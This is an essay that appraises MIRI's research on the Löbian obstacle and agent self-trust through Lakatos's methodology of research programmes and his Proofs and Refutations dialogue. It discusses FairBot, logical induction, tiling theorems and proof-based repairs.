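The definition of a logical inductor refers to traders and prices but not to self-trust, which follows as a theorem. MIRI's researchers had wanted a result like this since 2013, so it was not unexpected in Lakatos's original sense. It does pass Zahar's test, which counts a known fact as novel if it was not used to construct the theory, as with Mercury's orbit and general relativity.

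Work on the Löbian obstacle may not deserve the credit, since logical induction came from the study of mathematical uncertainty. Lakatos discusses a similar case in the 1970 essay. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists who believed him spent most of the century trying to remove the exceptions by purifying their samples. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school explained the exceptions by finding that what chemists called one pure element could be a mixture that only physical methods would separate. Lakatos calls this a side-result of a distant programme, yet he counts Prout's programme as a success. The work that produced logical induction was much less distant, since it came from the same institute and served the same core claims.

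Reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic, helped with an existing problem in game theory. Each player in a repeated game starts with a list of strategies the other might be using, and revises their probabilities during play. This works well if the player initially gives some probability to the strategy the opponent really uses, which game theorists call a grain of truth. But the opponent is choosing the best reply to a learner, and working out that reply usually takes a more complex program than any on the list. If the list contains every program that can consult a reflective oracle, it also contains the best replies, because such an oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein published this solution in 2016. It counts towards the repairs being progressive because it has little to do with approving successors.

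### Löb's theorem as a reason to cooperate

Löb's theorem itself also turned out to be useful in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's code. A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, as in Moshe Tennenholtz's work from 2004, but then one extra space in the opponent's code would prevent cooperation.

In 2013 Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky studied FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as PA is sound.

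It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and mutual betrayal looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let A be the statement that one of them cooperates and B the statement that the other does. PA proves each of these lines:

1. A ↔ □B, and B ↔ □A, from the two programs' code.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
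3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So the two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different styles. Line 3 is an instance of the soundness schema. A parent agent wants such instances for everything its successor might prove, but Löb's theorem prevents this. The FairBots need only one instance, which follows from their own rules, and Löb's theorem then lets them prove that they both cooperate.

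FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although betraying it would earn more. Before cooperating, a variant called PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays. When the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot will never find a proof that that program cooperates, and so that PA is consistent. PrudentBot therefore searches for this proof in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it exploits the program that cooperates with everybody.

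These programs search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Andrew Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, and Soares cites this work as an answer to whether realistic agents can cooperate in this way.

For any φ, true or false, and any fixed limit of n characters, T proves "if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then φ". There are only finitely many proofs up to that length. If one of them proves φ, T proves φ as well. If none does, T proves that there is no such proof. So nothing about φ follows from T proving the implication.

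Critch uses a statement φ(k) for each number k and a proof-length limit f(k) that grows fast enough with k. If T proves, in a single proof covering all large k, that φ(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then T also proves, in a single proof, that φ(k) is true for every k beyond some number. It follows that two FairBots cooperate if both search far enough. Both then do better than in the ordinary game's only Nash equilibrium, where both betray and neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

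However, this is weaker evidence for the workarounds than it looks, because FairBot uses none of them and Vladimir Slepnev had posted an argument of the same kind on the forum LessWrong in 2010, before any of them existed. FairBot does show that studying Löb's theorem in agents can produce useful results outside the original problem. That counts in favour of the programme if its core includes reasoning about reasoners in general, but it doesn't support any particular repair.

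### Costs that change place

The case that the programme is degenerating starts from the table's "cost added" column, which has an entry for every workaround. Anyone working with PA's standard provability predicate might have foreseen this, because Solovay had shown in 1976 that no general principle about it remained to be discovered. A researcher who kept to proofs could therefore only look for a less serious drawback, and sometimes found one. For example, a κ that decreases over time is a real improvement on a theory that grows weaker with nothing gained in return.

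Model polymorphism is harder to defend. Soares rejected a finite supply of reflection principles because it would treat only a symptom, yet his colleagues' method needs another inaccessible cardinal for each further update. A single proof covers any number of updates, which matters to an engineer, but it is hard to see how the method gets any closer to the underlying problem.

A more familiar complaint is that the repairs lack applications. The code written for HOL exposed difficulties that were not apparent in the theory, but there is little sign that it changed the theorem provers people build. No agent has used any of these repairs to replace itself, and the programs that now rewrite themselves rely on tests instead.

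By 2016 most of the effort had moved from proofs to probabilities. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had tried to extend their model to expected utility in 2013, and Christiano's work on probability dates from the same year, so the move was part of the plan well before the work on proofs slowed down. A critic may still see the change of formalism as abandoning a failing programme, but Lakatos allows for such changes. He writes that a degenerating programme can recover through "a creative shift in its positive heuristic".

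The stronger complaint is that the core may be too broad. If it consists only of the claim that AI safety needs a principled understanding of reasoning, then almost any good theorem about reasoning counts as a success, and no failed repair counts against it. Lakatos allows a core that nothing can refute, but he expects the protective belt around it to keep producing surprising results. The proof-based repairs last produced one in 2013, and logical induction produced one in 2016. The 2025 theorem that updateless agents tile was not a surprise, because it was designed to show exactly that.

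### What MIRI did next

In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions and said it would keep most of the results private. At the end of 2020 it reported that the new research had largely failed. Meanwhile, its work on the foundations of agency, including trust between agents, had continued in public on a small scale.

In 2024 MIRI put communication and policy ahead of research, and the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic that such work would yield important results in time. Demski, who had worked with Garrabrant at MIRI, is still looking for better tiling theorems. Logicians such as Łełyk and Walsh also continue to study descending chains for their own reasons.

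Researchers in the field disagree about what the slow progress means. In a forum exchange, a researcher with a similar agenda argued that it was weak evidence of the subject's difficulty, because a general theory of agency had never been MIRI's main aim. He thought the work on tiling only supplied examples from which one might later develop such a theory. A MIRI researcher replied that the aims had been close enough for the lack of progress to count as evidence at about half weight. But he did not think it should change anyone's mind very much, since MIRI had only about four researchers publicly working on these questions at any time over the previous decade. He added that the team had turned over almost completely twice, in about 2014 and 2017, while the subject moved from self-reference towards agents that are part of their environment, and then towards abstraction.

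The other researcher added a test like Lakatos's. If somebody solved the tiling problem without also learning a good deal about agency in general, he would distrust the solution and expect it to fail in practice.

### Appraisal and advice

A verdict of "degenerating" would not have meant that MIRI should stop. Lakatos insisted on this because such verdicts can be overturned. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain this rise, so the environmental programme moved ahead.

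Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and opponent, thought Lakatos faced a dilemma. A method that tells scientists to abandon degenerating programmes will end some that would have recovered, but a method that doesn't is hard to distinguish from "anything goes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lakatos chose to appraise programmes without advising anyone whether to abandon them, and asked only that their supporters admit the failures. It finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's letters and considers the problem open.

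In his 1970 essay, Lakatos writes that rejecting a programme means deciding to cease working on it. The only objective reason he recognises there for doing so is a rival that explains the old programme's successes and goes further. Work on self-trust has no such rival. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself without proofs, but it does not explain when an agent should rely on its later self, or why too much reliance leads to procrastination.

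The Open Philanthropy Project separated the two questions in 2016. It asked its advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of what they thought of the agenda, and then how useful more work of that kind would be for addressing the risks of AI. MIRI's decision in 2024 belongs with the second question because it depended on how soon powerful AI would arrive, and Lakatos's standard doesn't consider deadlines. It can be reasonable for someone who expects such systems within a few years to leave a programme that is still progressing, or for a logician without a deadline to stay with one that has stalled.

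## How the repairs compare with Lakatos's account of mathematical discovery

Lakatos studied how mathematics grows before he wrote about research programmes in empirical science. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) follows one conjecture through about 150 years of proofs and counterexamples. It is a dialogue between a teacher and students named after Greek letters, with the real history in the footnotes, and it continues in *Proofs and Refutations (II)* and two further parts. In the introduction, Lakatos predicts that students of metamathematics, the mathematical study of formal theories, will recognise the same patterns in their own field, which includes Löb's theorem.

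### What the students do with a hollow cube

The conjecture, due to Leonhard Euler, is about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6. The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1811:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. F has fallen by one, so V − E + F should now be 1.
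2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner. The total again stays the same.
4. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

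Gamma wants to surrender, which means scrapping the conjecture and trying something different. Delta prefers monster-barring. He denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube is two surfaces. When another student joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, so that V − E + F is 3, Delta adds another clause to his definition. Alpha suggests that he define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would leave nothing to investigate.

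Beta's method is exception-barring. He admits that the exceptions are real and limits the conjecture to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, and later to convex ones, which also have no dents. He ignores the proof when he chooses these limits. The teacher objects that Beta cannot know whether his safe area contains further exceptions, and that it leaves out many solids for which the formula holds.

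The teacher's own method is lemma-incorporation. He keeps the proof and looks for the step that failed. A picture frame, whose total is 0, cannot be stretched flat after a face is removed. He therefore calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat in this way, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra. A small cube standing on a larger one is simple, but its total is 3. The proof fails there because a diagonal can fail to cut the ring-shaped face around the small cube's base in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition, also taken from the proof, that every face be "simply connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts it in two.

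Rho has another method, monster-adjustment, which reinterprets the counterexample as an example. A spiky solid gives a total of −6 if one counts 12 star-shaped faces, but Rho counts 60 triangular faces instead, which gives 2.

### The informal proof that Löb's theorem upsets

The corresponding conjecture here is that a rational agent can approve a successor like itself. It also has an informal proof:

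1. The successor will act only on what the theory T proves.
2. Whatever T proves is true, as the parent assumes whenever it acts.
3. So the successor's actions will serve the goal.

The counterexample is an agent that reasons in a system such as Peano arithmetic. Löb's theorem shows that this agent is a counterexample and that the argument fails at the assumption in step 2. That assumption had seemed too obvious to mention, much as Cauchy never considered a polyhedron that could not be stretched flat.

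Each repair replaces the conjecture with a different one:

| Repair | What the conjecture becomes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Finite towers (T+100, T+99, …) | An agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory | Exception-barring |
| Herreshoff's chain | Agent n can approve agent n + 1 unless n codes a contradiction in ZF | Exception-barring |
| Fallenstein's sound chain | An agent can approve a successor if a calculation can check each instance of the goal | Exception-barring guided by a proof |
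| Split criterion | An agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule | Monster-barring |
| Parametric polymorphism | An agent can approve a successor like itself if the goal is safety for κ steps | Lemma-incorporation |
| Probabilities | An agent that does not rely on proof can trust its later self | A new proof |

### Why these labels fit

The finite towers are closer to Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra than to surrender, which means dropping the conjecture. The adviser who recommended towers in the 2016 reviews saw them as a safe area that is large enough in practice, and Soares's objection that they treat only a symptom is close to the teacher's complaint that Beta ignores the proof. They could still pass for surrender, because a successor with a weaker theory is no longer quite like its parent, whereas a convex polyhedron is still a polyhedron. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which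 relies on tests rather than proofs, is a better example of surrender.

Herreshoff's chain looks like lemma-incorporation because it turns an assumption into a condition, but that condition has no connection with the argument for trusting a successor, since contradictions in ZF have no bearing on whether the successor reasons well. Lakatos's dialogue includes an objection to adding unrelated conditions. A cylinder has no corners, two edges and three faces, so its total is 1, yet it arguably meets both of the teacher's conditions. Gamma proposes adding any lemma that the cylinder violates. Lambda replies that "all polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would then do, although it has nothing to do with the proof and would exclude even the cube. Herreshoff's condition is less arbitrary, because it blocks a particular step in the proof that the unconditioned chain is inconsistent.

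Restricting goals to those that a calculation can check instance by instance is a better kind of exception-barring. Fallenstein's chain provides only consistency, and the restriction selects goals for which consistency is enough. Lakatos's character Beta comes to see that the best exception-barrers study the proof closely, and that the teacher's method is a limiting case of theirs.

The teacher's worry about leaving too much outside the safe area also applied. Pakhomov and Walsh's Π2-sound chain covers goals that Fallenstein's does not, and their result on Π3-soundness limits how much further such chains can go. In the dialogue, Omega wants a theorem with no counterexamples inside its boundary and no further examples outside it. The results on chains come closer to such a theorem than anything else in the literature on the obstacle.

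The split criterion is monster-barring because it avoids the counterexample by reclassifying it. Building an agent no longer counts as an ordinary action, so the parent does not have to show that it serves the goal. As with Delta's definitions, new monsters then appear, such as the proof-finding device that opens a valve, and the criterion needs another clause to handle them. The criterion also resembles Alpha's mocking definition, because if an acceptable successor is one that follows the parent's rule, a parent can of course accept a successor like itself.

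Parametric polymorphism begins with a smaller move from the dialogue. Gamma points out that taking a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube removes no edge or corner, so step 3 of Cauchy's proof is false as stated. The teacher changes "triangle" to "boundary triangle", and has to change it again when that fails too. Fallenstein similarly weakened the step from "provable" to "true", so that it lowers κ by one. The weaker step is enough only if the goal also drops by one at each handover, and this requirement led to the concept of safety for κ steps. This is why parametric polymorphism counts as lemma-incorporation, even though hardly anyone would want that kind of safety for its own sake.

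The move to probabilities is not a surrender, because the conjecture is about rational agents rather than proofs. In Lakatos's dialogue, Omega describes another proof of Euler's formula, by Joseph Gergonne, in which one looks into the polyhedron through a transparent face and sees all the other faces at once. It works for a different class of solids than Cauchy's proof does. Beta concludes that different proofs of the same conjecture yield different theorems. Similarly, the self-trust theorem about logical inductors and the work on chains are different results that came from the same conjecture, so the theorem does not mend any of the proof-based repairs.

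Within the work on expected utility, the 2025 theorem on updateless agents is a clear case of lemma-incorporation, because it states five assumptions of the argument as conditions. A condition added in this way may assume nearly everything the theorem was meant to prove. In Lakatos's dialogue, the teacher says to remove the triangles in such a way that V − E + F does not change, and Kappa mocks this by agreeing that V − E + F will then not change. Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that the agent expects its future choice to turn out as well as the best plan it can name, is open to a similar objection.

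The teacher can answer Kappa that his own lemma makes a real claim, namely that a suitable order of removal exists. In 1941 H. Reichardt proved this claim for every simple polyhedron, so it was not needed as a condition. Deriving Faith in Joint Argmax from something more basic would likewise make it unnecessary as a separate assumption in the 2025 theorem, but nobody has found such a derivation.

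Monster-adjustment also has a counterpart, in a 2021 forum post that rejects any definition of trust under which an agent does not trust itself. With a better definition, the proof-based agent becomes an example of self-trust. As with Rho's triangles, this interpretation is possible but doesn't rule out the other one, since the parent still cannot prove that its successor's actions will be good.

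### Three principles as hidden lemmas

The best evidence that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff followed the teacher's method is their analysis of the informal argument, rather than any of the repairs. They asked what the argument assumed and found the three conflicting principles: an agent does not predict its successor's actions, the two share the same design, and the agent judges building another agent by its consequences.

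This helps to classify earlier and later proposals. In 2004 Yudkowsky correctly objected to Wei Dai's test, which only compares what two provers can prove, but he named no general principle that the test gave up. Since 2013 one can say that the test ignores consequences, as the split criterion does. The finite towers give up sameness of design. The critic who wanted agents to become only programs they can analyse gave up the Vingean principle. A good proof-analysis should classify cases in this way, much as "simple" and "simply connected" classify the counterexamples to Euler's formula.

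However, the analysis stops short of the better theorem with which Lakatos's method ends. Löb's theorem refutes step 2, the inference from "provable" to "true", and the three principles only explain why the parent needs that inference. Nor can any of the principles easily become a condition of an improved theorem. The teacher loses little by excluding picture frames from his theorem, because plenty of interesting solids remain. MIRI's researchers wanted to keep all three principles, so a theorem about agents that violate one of them would not have served their purpose. They did have a precise list of conflicting demands, which is valuable.

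### Whether the new concepts found other work

Lakatos's students judge a concept partly by what it later applies to. "Simple" was introduced to exclude picture frames, but Cauchy's proof for simple polyhedra also works on a globe with a political map drawn on it, provided that no country is ring-shaped, and nobody had thought of a globe as a polyhedron. Zeta then makes the picture frame by pasting two ordinary polyhedra together along two separate circuits. This removes four faces, so the combined value of V − E + F falls from 4 to 0. Each further polyhedron attached this way lowers it by another 2. By then the students are discussing the topology of surfaces, and the solids they started with hardly matter.

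No concept from work on the Löbian obstacle has spread that far. Safety for κ steps became safety for t updates in model polymorphism, but that was another attempt at the same problem. Vingean reflection is mainly the name of a research topic. The principle behind it has been more useful, because it can be used to identify solutions that avoid the problem. Demski and colleagues, for example, used it to explain why they were not satisfied with the tiling result for UDT 1.1, which fixes all its actions in advance.

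Tiling has the best record of the three. It applies to decision theories that involve no proofs. In the coin-toss example, one such theory fails to tile because it refuses to pay, and Löb's theorem has nothing to do with that failure. Some of the credit belongs to Dai, though, who had already based updateless decision theory on prior commitment in 2009, before the 2013 draft. Most people who use the concept also still work on trust between agents.

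The procrastination paradox does better than any of these, and the dialogue helps explain why. Pi, one of the students, distinguishes freak counterexamples, which people stumble on, from those that a theory produces as it grows. Zeta's picture frame is of the second kind, since the construction that yields it also explains it. The paradox is also of this kind, because it came from asking what agents would do with the trust that an infinite chain gives them, and the answer showed what was wrong with that trust.

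### Whether anyone had such agents in mind

The comparison is open to serious doubt because Euler's formula was about objects people already cared about. Mathematicians had studied cubes and pyramids since antiquity, and any definition of "polyhedron" had to include the cube. Two mathematicians, Simon Lhuilier and Johann Hessel, found the hollow cube by looking at crystals inside other crystals. The conjecture about successors has no similar set of agreed examples. People do train successors and trust them, but no formal agent was known to approve its equal while respecting all three principles. When a repair fails, it is therefore hard to tell whether the conjecture is false or the model of an agent is poor.

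Critics of the programme can also use monster-barring. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* describes monsters as objects that nobody had in mind when the conjecture was proposed. Christiano might say this of an agent that acts only on proofs, since the rational agents we know trust themselves because of experience. Lakatos gives that reply some credit through Pi, who argues that Delta never shifted his ground. In Pi's view, the formula was true for the solids Euler had in mind, and the critics refuted it by stretching the word "polyhedron" without noticing.

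But Pi also thinks that knowledge grows through such stretching, provided that a theory eventually explains the new cases. An unsettled definition is therefore no objection in itself, since "polyhedron" had several definitions and finally dropped out of the theorem. The source of the new definitions matters more. *Understanding Trust* defines trust as not wanting to modify one's later self, which is much weaker than expecting the later self to do well. If the definition's main merit is that more agents satisfy it, it resembles Alpha's joke. Its defenders can point out that some agents still fail it, including the one that refuses to pay. That seems a fair defence, though the examples are fewer and more artificial than Lhuilier's crystals.

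### Where Lakatos's two standards disagree

Starting a tower at an ever higher ordinal is bad practice by both standards. The procrastination paradox counts as a good result under both, as an unplanned result under one and as a counterexample the theory generated under the other. The standards also share some vocabulary. When the students extend Euler's formula to cover ring-shaped faces and then cavities, Gamma complains that the last two steps are "not growth, but degeneration".

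The two standards give different results for Fallenstein's sound chain. It gets no credit as a step in a research programme, but it is among the best responses to a counterexample, because its restriction on goals follows from what consistency can guarantee. Herreshoff's chain does poorly as a response to a counterexample, because its condition is unrelated to trust, but it led to the paradox, and that new content counts heavily in its favour as a step in a research programme.

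The standards differ most on the three principles. These predicted nothing and settled no outside question, so they count for little in an appraisal of the programme. *Proofs and Refutations*, however, treats finding an argument's hidden assumptions as a large part of mathematical progress, even before it has produced a theorem.

The dialogue is less helpful on when to stop. Alpha says that depth is only a matter of taste and asks who will decide, and Gamma suggests that mathematics should have critics, as literature does. The later standard relies partly on a record of results instead of taste, and a critic can check that record over ten or twenty years.
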